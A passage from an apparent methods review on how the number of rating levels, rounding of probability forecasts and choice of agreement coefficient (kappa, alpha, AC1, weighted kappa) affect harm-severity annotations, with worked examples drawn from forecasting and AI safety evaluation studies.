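For a = 0.6 the formula gives 0.20 with two categories, 0.40 with three, 0.53 with seven and 0.60 with a hundred. Two raters who guess at random agree half the time on a two-point scale but almost never on a long one, so 60% agreement is barely above chance on two points and far above it on a long scale. The plateau at seven therefore comes from the shrinking role of chance and is not evidence of what people can distinguish. The calculation also holds agreement at 60% for every scale length, though real raters are unlikely to pick the same point out of a hundred that often.

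Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated samples of 50 to 500 people answering 30 related questions with two to nine options each. Reliability and validity both improved with more options. They put the best number at four to seven, because both measures dropped with fewer than four options and hardly rose with more than seven. Bandalos and Enders (1996), in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, also found that the gains peaked at five or seven points. In their simulation, ratings were more reliable when their distribution was shaped like that of the underlying trait.

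In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) tested the assumption behind such results. Each simulated respondent has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The respondent perceives that score with some random error and reports the level that contains the perceived value. The levels divide the range from −2 to 2 into equal intervals.

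When the size of the error did not depend on the scale, more options never hurt. The match between ratings and true scores improved quickly up to about five options and levelled off somewhere between five and ten. The reason is that two kinds of error add up. One is the respondent's own noise, with standard deviation σ, and the other comes from rounding to a level of width w:

error variance ≈ σ² + w² / 12

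With σ = 0.5, the total is about 0.33 for four levels, 0.28 for seven and 0.25 for a hundred. Extra levels shrink only the rounding part, which is already small compared with the noise at seven levels. But a longer scale doesn't increase the total as long as σ stays fixed.

People may not have a fixed σ. Someone who can reliably tell "mildly" from "moderately" harmful may be unable to tell whether a message deserves 62 or 67. Preston and Colman cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can distinguish only about seven magnitudes along a single dimension. Long scales can also tire raters, who may then choose round numbers or repeat the same answer.

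Sun and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which the noise grew with the number of options. The best number was then seven, five or four, depending on whether the noise grew slowly, moderately or quickly. The error formula comes close to these results. In the simulations σ was equal to c × k, where k is the number of levels and c was 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. The width w is 4/k, so the total error is smallest when

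k⁴ = 4 / (3c²)

which gives 6.8, 4.8 and 3.4 levels. The formula also shows that better raters justify surprisingly few extra levels. A rater with a quarter of the noise can use only twice as many.

The recommendation of four to seven levels thus depends on how fast noise grows, and Sun and colleagues chose the growth rates instead of measuring them. They think human error must depend on the number of options, but concede that experiments could test this. Some results favor finer scales. In a study they describe, people reported their moods six times a day for two weeks, using either a seven-point scale or a slider. The slider ratings correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

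### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Unlike a restaurant rating, a forecast can eventually be checked against events. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used this to test intelligence analysts' common practice of stating probabilities in words. Many defend the practice by arguing that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions.

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 numerical probability forecasts on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

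The bins imitate the language of intelligence reports. Phrases such as "we assess" convey only that something is probably true, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, since analysts often use confidence as a substitute for probability. Official lists of probability terms have seven bins. One list divides the range equally, while another, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, has narrow bins at the ends, with "almost certain" starting at 95%, and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely".

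The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, where a higher score means worse forecasts.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven bins, narrow at the ends | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
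| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, lost by far the most accuracy, partly because their original errors were so small that any added error is large as a percentage. Median losses, which are less affected by extreme cases, are lower but show the same pattern. On the median question, coarsening forecasts into two bins made superforecasters' scores 142% worse and everyone's 22% worse.

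For example, suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.0196. Seven equal bins change the forecast to about 7% and make the expected score 13% worse. Three bins change it to 17%, which more than doubles the score, and two bins change it to 25%, which makes the score 270% worse. With a narrow bin at the bottom, the forecast moves only to about 3% and the score barely changes. Well-placed cut points prevented most of the accuracy loss that the superforecasters had with seven equal bins.

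Friedman and colleagues also measured the effect of rounding in each part of the scale. In the lowest and highest of the seven equal bins (forecasts below about 14% or above 86%), rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, compared with less than 2% worse in the middle bin. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. It also improved their average score under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Many people who say 1% should say something nearer 7%, and rounding happens to correct them. But when a source can tell 1% from 10%, rounding loses that information.

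Another way to express the result is as the number of equal bins a set of forecasts needs before rounding no longer causes a detectable loss of accuracy. Questions needed 6.1 bins on average, although 42% needed more than seven. Individual superforecasters averaged 11.3. The regression implies about 3.6 for a man of average skill and age who was not a superforecaster. That number may be too low, because detecting a small loss takes many forecasts.

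An hour of training in probability added about two-thirds of a bin, and working in a team added about 0.4 of a bin. Education and numeracy test scores made no detectable difference once forecasting skill was taken into account. Friedman and colleagues conclude that organisations can teach useful precision and don't have to hire people who already have it.

The study is a limited test of verbal scales. It did not randomly assign forecasters to use words, so it shows how rounding affects numerical forecasts, not how the same people would have done with seven phrases. It also assumes that readers know the correct midpoint of each phrase, which real readers do not. For example, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote "a fair chance of success", and President Kennedy took the odds to be favourable.

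### Whether numbers mislead

Those who prefer words also object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. A textbook on intelligence warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". If so, an operator who sees "0.46" might trust a classifier more than an operator who sees MEDIUM would, and act too quickly.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how the precision of probability estimates affects decisions with 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or military aid. Some saw the chances in words and others in percentages. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information.

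Online participants supported the actions 0.45 points less on average when they saw percentages. In one group of 199 officials, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 with percentages, and willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other group, of 208 officials, support fell by only 0.10 overall, which was not statistically significant.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because the words and numbers may not have meant the same thing to readers. The researchers converted each phrase into roughly the middle of its official range, so "unlikely" became about 35%, but a review they cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean 16%. In the hostage scenario, "unlikely" described the chance of harming innocent civilians, so readers given percentages may have thought the mission was more dangerous than readers given words did. That would explain some of their caution and could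 even hide a small tendency to trust numbers too much.

The same problem affects any label whose range officials chose without asking readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found that people understood probability terms better when researchers set the ranges from evidence about how people use the words than when the ranges came from the official lists of the UN climate panel or of US and British intelligence.

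Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that using numbers instead of words made people's probability estimates less accurate. They asked 208 officials and 1,561 online participants to estimate probabilities for 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. About half the participants used percentages, and the rest chose among seven phrases. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers rounded the percentages to the same seven levels. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap for online participants was 11%.

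The people using numbers gave estimates too close to 0 and 100%. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. The researchers suggest that someone who wants to leave room for doubt may start at certainty and come down to 90 or 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%. Weak estimators caused most of the gap. Among participants with better than median scores, using numbers did no significant harm.

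Some of the difference may come from the scoring. If participants reserved "remote" for tiny probabilities, the researchers' conversion treated their answers as more cautious than they intended. When the researchers used the meanings people typically give to the phrases, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% online. The researchers also rounded the percentages, which removed any benefit their extra detail might have had. The experiment therefore shows that numbers encouraged overconfidence, but not that seven phrases carry more information overall.

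Training may reduce the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved probability judgments in a study of 1,894 national security officials. On balance, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser favour numbers, as long as people acknowledge their drawbacks.

### Asking for a level and rounding to one

Preston and Colman's respondents became less consistent when they had 101 options, while superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them. These findings are compatible because the response scale was changed before people answered, whereas the forecasts were rounded afterwards. Changing the scale changes how much people round and may also change the noise in their answers, since a person facing 101 options can get confused, tired or overconfident. Rounding an answer afterwards removes detail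 without changing the noise in the person's judgment.

Rounding forecasts after they are made changes w but not σ in the error formula. It helped some forecasters only because it moved overconfident estimates away from the ends of the scale. An analyst could correct overconfidence directly, without merging forecasts that should stay distinct.

The findings also overlap. In the shop experiment, most of the gains in reliability came by about seven options, and in the tournament, seven equal bins raised the average error for forecasters as a whole by only 1.9%. However, seven equal bins were far too few for a small group of the tournament's forecasters.

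A harm dataset's rating scale and the format in which it stores ratings are therefore separate choices. A project might reasonably ask annotators to choose one of five levels and still be wrong to store only the majority label. If five annotators use a four-level scale, their average can take 16 different values, but the majority label can take only four.

Adding annotators can also reduce error more than adding levels. With σ = 0.5, one rater on a hundred-point scale has an error variance of about 0.25. The average of three raters on a four-level scale has an error variance of about 0.11, if their mistakes are independent and the levels are evenly spaced. Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit from using three questions rather than three raters. The extra questions improved the measurement at every scale length but didn't change the best number of options. However, averaging doesn't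 reduce errors that all the raters share.

### What carries over to harm ratings

The forecasting results apply most directly to a safety classifier's harm probability. A program can report decimals without fatigue, and reducing its output to four levels does not make the underlying score less noisy. Binning reduces accuracy more when the score is better. A classifier that ranks messages badly loses little because, like the untrained forecasters' estimates, its scores contain little useful detail. One that can separate a 1% chance of harm from a 10% chance resembles a superforecaster, and loses most if its lowest level, where nearly all messages fall, is wide.

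The comparison works only if someone can find out what happened. The tournament's organisers wrote each question so that a judge could settle it later. The survey by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also included five questions that nobody could settle at the time, such as whether senior Pakistani intelligence officers knew where Osama bin Laden was hiding. Such questions are common even in national security, where Friedman notes that the line between success and failure is often subjective.

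Harm ratings usually have no observed outcome to be scored against. If a moderator removes the message about leaving in an ambulance, nobody learns whether its author would have hurt someone. If it stays up and nothing happens, it may have been a joke or a threat that the author decided not to carry out. An evaluator can use a careful panel's verdict as the outcome instead, but a good Brier score then shows only that the classifier predicts the panel's verdict. Rounding experiments on such data would measure how much information about that verdict is lost by rounding.

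Without recorded outcomes, it is also hard to know which raters are accurate enough to justify a fine scale. The Good Judgment Project could identify superforecasters because it had their track records. Moderators have no comparable record, so one who can tell a 2% threat from a 6% threat looks the same as one who gives precise numbers without that ability.

Harm severity ratings can't be checked against a later outcome, so the experiments on rating scales are a closer guide than the forecasting studies. They support using roughly five to seven levels rather than three for an individual rater, but the results apply only loosely to harm ratings. Preston and Colman's respondents were rating their own experiences, and Preston and Colman warn against generalising to other kinds of people and scales. Annotators judge harm to strangers, sometimes hundreds of times a day, which may make long scales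 more tiring. They also often work from a written definition of each level, while the shop scales had labels only at the ends. Four well-defined levels could work better than seven vague ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

A harm-rating project could run the retest part of Preston and Colman's experiment on its own annotators without knowing any outcomes. It would assign each annotator a scale with three, five, seven or a hundred levels and have them rate the same messages twice, a few weeks apart. If annotators using the hundred-level scale were less consistent than the others, the project would have direct evidence that its annotators' noise grows with the number of options.

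## Agreement coefficients and what they show about harm ratings

Harm datasets rarely include a retest. Most measure reliability by having two or more raters label the same items and reporting an agreement coefficient, which is usually 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* computed 20 such coefficients on each of four data sets and got very different values for the same ratings.

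### How the coefficients work

Per cent agreement is the share of items that two raters label identically. It overstates reliability, because raters who guess also agree some of the time. Most other coefficients correct for this with the formula

coefficient = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. They differ mainly in how they define chance.

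Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, p_e, is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, but at the rates that rater actually used. If one annotator calls 6% of messages harmful and another calls 10% harmful, p_e is 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.85.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of ratings drawn at random from all raters' pooled ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For two raters and a yes/no label, it is usually close to kappa.

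Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on items they find hard. It estimates how often this produces agreement from how evenly the raters use the levels. With k levels, and π as the average share of ratings at each level,

p_e = sum of π × (1 − π) over all levels / (k − 1)

As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this can never exceed 0.5.

Kappa and AC1 treat a disagreement between "low" and "medium" as equal to one between "low" and "high". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two ratings are close. The lost credit is proportional to the distance between the ratings with linear weights, and to the square of that distance with quadratic weights. On a five-level scale, a one-level disagreement earns 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. Alpha can also take distance into account, in several ways.

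The intraclass correlation has no chance term. It treats ratings as numbers and asks how much of their variation comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

One version counts it as disagreement when a rater is consistently stricter than the others, and another ignores this.

| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Near misses |
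|---|---|---|
| Per cent agreement | Nothing | Count as full disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | Random labels at each rater's own rates | Count as full disagreement |
| Weighted kappa | Same as kappa | Earn partial credit |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random pairs from the pooled ratings | Depend on the distance measure chosen |
| AC1 | Guessing on hard items, at most 0.5 | Count as full disagreement |
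| AC2 | Same as AC1, adjusted for the weights | Earn partial credit |
| Intraclass correlation | No chance term | Count by squared distance |

Suppose one annotator rates four messages 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-level scale, and a stricter one rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never agree exactly, so per cent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.23. Weighted kappa is 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with quadratic weights. The intraclass correlation is 0.77 if the difference in strictness counts as disagreement and 1 if it doesn't. Either annotator's ratings can be used to rank the messages, but a rule that blocks everything rated 4 or more would block one message using the first annotator's ratings and two using the stricter annotator's.

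Weighting usually raises kappa, because most disagreements are between labels close together on the scale, but it can lower it. For *IndicSafe*, a safety benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had bilingual annotators check 3,000 labels from an LLM judge. The paper orders the four labels as unsafe, ambiguous, refusal and safe. For answers to prompts about misinformation, kappa rose from 0.59 without weights to 0.71 with quadratic weights. For hate speech, it fell from 0.66 to 0.61, which happens when too many disagreements span most of the scale. The paper acknowledges that the labels are not strictly ordinal, and a different order would have given different weighted values.

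### When harm is rare

Two annotators label 100 messages. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are harmful. They disagree on the other 8, with each annotator flagging 4 that the other considers safe. Agreement is 92%.

Each annotator flagged 6 of the 100 messages, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.06² + 0.94², or 0.887. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Alpha is also 0.29. For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91.

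If the annotators instead agree on 46 safe messages and 46 harmful ones and again split the other 8 evenly, agreement is still 92%, but kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 0.84. Statisticians call the low kappa when harm is rare the kappa paradox.

Gwet (2002), in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, regards such results as a flaw in kappa and objects to its chance term. A chance term of 0.887 implies that annotators who read all 100 messages could have reached nearly all their agreement by luck. The handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* adds that multiplying the raters' rates gives a probability of agreement only if the ratings are independent. Competent annotators' ratings of the same messages are not independent, so the chapter argues that the product has no particular meaning.

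Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that AC1 uses an expected disagreement rate where kappa uses an expected agreement rate. In the example, AC1's chance term of 0.113 is exactly 1 minus kappa's 0.887. As a result, AC1 can be well above zero even when the two sets of ratings are unrelated. Two annotators who each flagged 6 out of 100 messages at random would agree on about 89% of the messages. They would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.87, close to the 0.91 of the annotators who read the messages.

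The low kappa is a useful warning about harm ratings because when one annotator flags a message, the other agrees only 2 times out of 6. A team that trains a classifier on those flags has very unreliable examples of harm, even if the annotators agree well about the safe messages.

Careful annotators can still have a low kappa when harmful messages are rare. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the messages are harmful, their kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are harmful, it falls to 0.23, because most of their flags are now false alarms, while AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.89. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, so neither coefficient measures skill alone, and comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful content can be misleading.

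It helps to report agreement separately for each label:

agreement on harm = 2 × both harmful / (2 × both harmful + disagreements)

This gives 4/12, or 33%, for the rare-harm messages, and the same calculation gives 96% for "safe". Publishing the full table of how often each pair of labels occurred is even better, because readers can then calculate any coefficient for two raters.

Verbal grades for coefficients make the confusion worse. On the most common scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. They devised the scale for kappa, and Vach and Gerke warn against using it for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological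 studies*. If it were used for both coefficients, the rare-harm annotators' agreement would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

### Merging and adding levels

Changing the number of levels also changes the coefficients. Suppose two annotators rate 100 messages on a four-level scale and disagree mostly about whether a message's harm is negligible or low.

| | B: negligible | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
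|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: negligible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A: low | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A: medium | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A: high | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

An analyst can keep the four levels or merge them into two at any of three cut points. The weighted figures below use quadratic weights, and alpha is the ordinal version.

| Scale | Exact agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Alpha | AC1 | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
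| All four levels | 76% | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Negligible against the rest | 80% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Medium or high against the rest | 98% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| High against the rest | 98% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Merging categories never lowers exact agreement, because it can only turn disagreements into agreements. The other coefficients can rise or fall. Merging all the categories above "negligible" keeps the distinction the annotators find hard and discards the ones they find easy, so weighted kappa drops from 0.87 to 0.52. Merging "negligible" with "low" removes the hard distinction, and every coefficient rises.

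With linear weights, the four-level kappa is 0.71. This is an average of the three yes/no kappas, with more weight on cut points that divide the messages more evenly, so it can be 0.71 even when the kappa at one cut point is only 0.52.

Ordinal alpha is much lower than quadratic weighted kappa here because it sets the distance between two levels by how many ratings fall between them, counting half of the ratings at each of the two levels. The annotators disagree over "negligible" and "low", and because 70% of the ratings are "negligible", the step between those levels is about four times as large as the step from "low" to "medium".

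Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, while linear weighted kappa changes less. The same pattern appears in a simple model where two raters perceive harm as a normally distributed quantity and their perceptions correlate at 0.8. They rate harm on a scale with two levels divided at the mean, four levels with cut points one standard deviation apart, or 100 narrow levels.

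| Levels | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Linear weighted kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | AC2 (quadratic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Each rater perceives the same things in every row, but kappa falls almost to zero because the raters seldom pick the same point out of 100. (The simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues gave the opposite result because it held exact agreement fixed.) Quadratic weighted kappa rises towards 0.8, the correlation between the raters' perceptions. Brenner and Kliebsch note that under certain conditions quadratic weighted kappa equals both the ordinary correlation and the intraclass correlation, so those rise too. The increase is partly genuine, because finer ratings keep more of what the raters perceived, but it doesn't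 mean the raters have become more consistent.

Annotators in a study that reports an agreement coefficient of 0.80 on a ten-level harm scale may be no better than those in a study that reports 0.65 on a three-level scale. To compare them, an analyst would have to reduce each scale to two categories at an equivalent cut point, such as "would we remove this?", and check that harmful content was about equally common in both studies.

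Levels that nobody uses can affect some coefficients. Adding three empty levels to the yes/no scale in the rare-harm example leaves kappa at 0.29 but raises AC1 from 0.91 to 0.92. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of levels, rises from 0.84 to 0.90. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* dismisses this concern, arguing that adding dummy categories to inflate a coefficient is malpractice and has nothing to do with statistics. But harm scales can have nearly empty levels simply because few messages deserve the top rating.

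### Eight models and the line between no harm and mild harm

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports 82,256 harm ratings of eight models' responses to 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators used five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". For each model, the table shows three measures of agreement and two features of its responses.

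| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% | 63% |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 66% | 40% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 61% | 31% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 38% | 2% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 45% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 81% | 1% |
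| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 89% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 73% | Under 1% |

Annotator agreement measured by AC2 was highest for the two Claude models and lowest for the two Pixtral models. Agreement measured by alpha, however, was much higher for both Pixtral models than for either Claude model. Ford and colleagues explain that nearly all disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were between neighbouring levels, which AC2 penalises only lightly. Across all models, the most common disagreement was between levels 1 and 2. This is unsurprising because level 1 means "no harm or negative impact" and level 2 means "minor, negligible impact".

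A high AC2 is easy to get when ratings bunch at one end of the scale. If two annotators assigned levels at random, in the proportions Claude Sonnet 4.5 received, AC2 with quadratic weights would be about 0.88. Random ratings in Pixtral 12B's proportions would give about −0.10. The reported AC2 of 0.96 for Claude is only slightly above its random value, while the 0.77 for Pixtral is far above its own, even though annotators had larger disagreements about Pixtral.

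Rare harm alone doesn't explain the low alphas either. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received the lowest rating 81% of the time, yet their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36. Refusals probably account for much of the difference. Most of GPT-4o's harmless responses were stock refusals such as "I can't help with that", which leave little room for disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always gave a real answer, and a careful answer to a dangerous question could plausibly be rated "not at all" or "mildly" harmful. GPT-4o also had about as many "extremely harmful" ratings as "mildly harmful" ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seven times as many mild ratings as extreme ones.

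Ford and colleagues conclude that some models' responses are inherently ambiguous, and that the disagreement is not random noise or annotator error. That may be right, but agreement coefficients can't separate ambiguity from carelessness. Having the same annotators rate the responses again would help, because careless annotators would contradict themselves more often than annotators with different but stable standards.

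### Severity cut at level 2

*MHSafeEval* describes its LLM judge as strongly aligned with clinical experts. Two experts gave yes/no verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues. The paper compared these verdicts with the LLM's severity ratings, converted to yes/no using a cutoff of 2. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Harm is the common label here, so the prevalence effect is reversed. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the counts for the expert who agreed most with the LLM.

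| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| LLM: severity 2 or more | 75 | 5 |
| LLM: severity 1 | 7 | 4 |

The LLM agreed with this expert on 79 of 91 dialogues, or 86.8%. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed on 82, or 90%. Kappa would be 0 for that judge and is 0.33 for the LLM, which recognised some of the safe dialogues. Still, the LLM flagged as harmful five of the nine dialogues that this expert considered safe and 14 of the 23 that the other expert considered safe.

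The low kappa therefore points to a real weakness in the judge. It rarely misses harm in this sample, but it may overstate how often chatbots cause harm, because its attack success rate counts every rating of 2 or more. The evidence is limited, since one expert rated only 9 dialogues safe and the other only 23. The check also does not test whether the judge can tell level 3 from level 5, because the experts gave only yes/no verdicts.

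*MHSafeEval* also had an LLM from another company re-rate the replies. The two LLMs agreed on whether a reply was harmful between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on which chatbot had written it. The comparison treats 50% as chance agreement, which assumes that each LLM is equally likely to call a reply harmful or harmless. If both called most replies harmful, chance agreement would be higher than 50% and the results would look even worse.

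### Reporting both severity and the yes/no label

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reasoning models produce harmful content while working towards an answer. Two LLM judges scored each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. A score of 4 or more counted as unsafe. To check the judges, three people scored 80 of the texts in the same way, giving 1,600 scores per person.

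The study reports agreement, averaged over pairs of raters, on both the raw scores and the yes/no label its results depend on.

| Text | Pairs of raters | Exact agreement | Correlation of scores | Kappa for unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Two people | 81% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning | LLM and person | 85% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Final answer | Two people | 84% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Final answer | LLM and person | 87% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

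The LLMs agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Kappa is more informative here than exact agreement because most texts have nothing to do with most of the principles, and raters can easily agree, for example, that instructions for picking a lock score 1 for environmental safety. These easy ratings also raise kappa and the correlation somewhat, since both partly reflect agreement about which principles apply.

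In the headline results, a text counts as unsafe if it scores 4 or more on any of the twenty principles, but the agreement check measures agreement on each principle separately. The published figures therefore don't show how well raters agree about whole texts. Small error rates on each principle can add up to a large one for the whole text. If a judge wrongly flagged each principle 1% of the time, independently, it would flag about 18% of safe texts.

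### Shared errors and decision thresholds

Agreement coefficients do not detect errors that raters share. Ford and colleagues used only native speakers of US English as annotators, and they warn that perceptions of harm vary across cultures. If none of the annotators recognised an insult from another country, they would agree perfectly that it was harmless. High agreement also does not show that the levels form a proper scale, since alpha can be high even when the categories are out of order.

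Disagreement can also be less serious than a coefficient suggests. In the four-level example, the annotators often disagreed about whether a message was "negligible" or "low", but most of their disagreement would not affect an operator who removes only messages rated "medium" or higher. They would disagree about whether to remove 2 messages out of 100.

With a different threshold, the same disagreement could determine the result. Ford and colleagues counted any harmful content as a successful attack, and found that both GPT and Claude models became easier to attack from one generation to the next. Their published ratings show how much this finding depends on that threshold.

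| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly harmful or worse | 19% | 27% | 11% | 19% |
| Moderately harmful or worse | 15% | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| Very harmful or worse | 9% | 5% | 3% | 4% |

GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o if "mildly harmful" ratings count as harmful, but better if only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse do. With the stricter cutoff, the Claude models still show an increase, but a much smaller one. These are raw shares, and the two generations had different numbers of annotators (17 and 12), so a change in how readily people chose "mildly harmful" could explain part of the shift. The conclusion about GPT depends on the line between levels 1 and 2, where the annotators disagreed most often.

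## How annotators from different groups use a severity scale

People use scales differently, so two annotators who see the same amount of harm in a text may rate it 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people scored texts from 0 to 100, and only one preferred the ends of the scale, giving 391 texts a 0 and 234 a 100.

### Scale use and perceived harm

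Groups can also differ in how they use a scale. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), participants in Argentina and Italy chose one of the two end levels for 48% of their ratings, compared with 26% in Japan. Japanese participants also gave higher ratings on average. The paper treats both differences as rating habits and corrects for them by expressing each rating relative to that participant's own average and spread.

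In a harm dataset, that correction could remove annotators' views along with their habits in using the scale, because people who find most of the content harmful also have a high average rating.

A habit of choosing high levels should raise all of a person's ratings, while a different view of harm may affect only certain content, so it helps to check whether two groups differ on every item or only on some. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) re-analysed four datasets of harmful comments with a model that gives each annotator their own baseline. With those baselines included, traits such as age, gender and ethnicity had no clear effect by themselves in the two datasets it analysed in full. But some traits changed how people reacted to particular content. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. A habit of rating everything high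 can't explain that, although a habit of using the ends of the scale might, because it exaggerates every difference between items.

Offensiveness ratings vary far more between individuals than between countries. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate comments on a five-level scale. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for world regions. Half the participants read a definition of the top label, "extremely offensive". Regional differences were smaller in that half but did not disappear, so they did not come only from different readings of the label. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, which suggests that they perceived more harm.

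### The image-safety dataset

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed public data on how different groups rate harm. The researchers recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups. Each group was a combination of gender (men or women), age (18–27, 28–43, or 44 and over) and ethnicity (White, Black, Latinx, South Asian or East Asian).

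Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them. They rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Five trained raters had already labelled each image safe or unsafe under safety guidelines.

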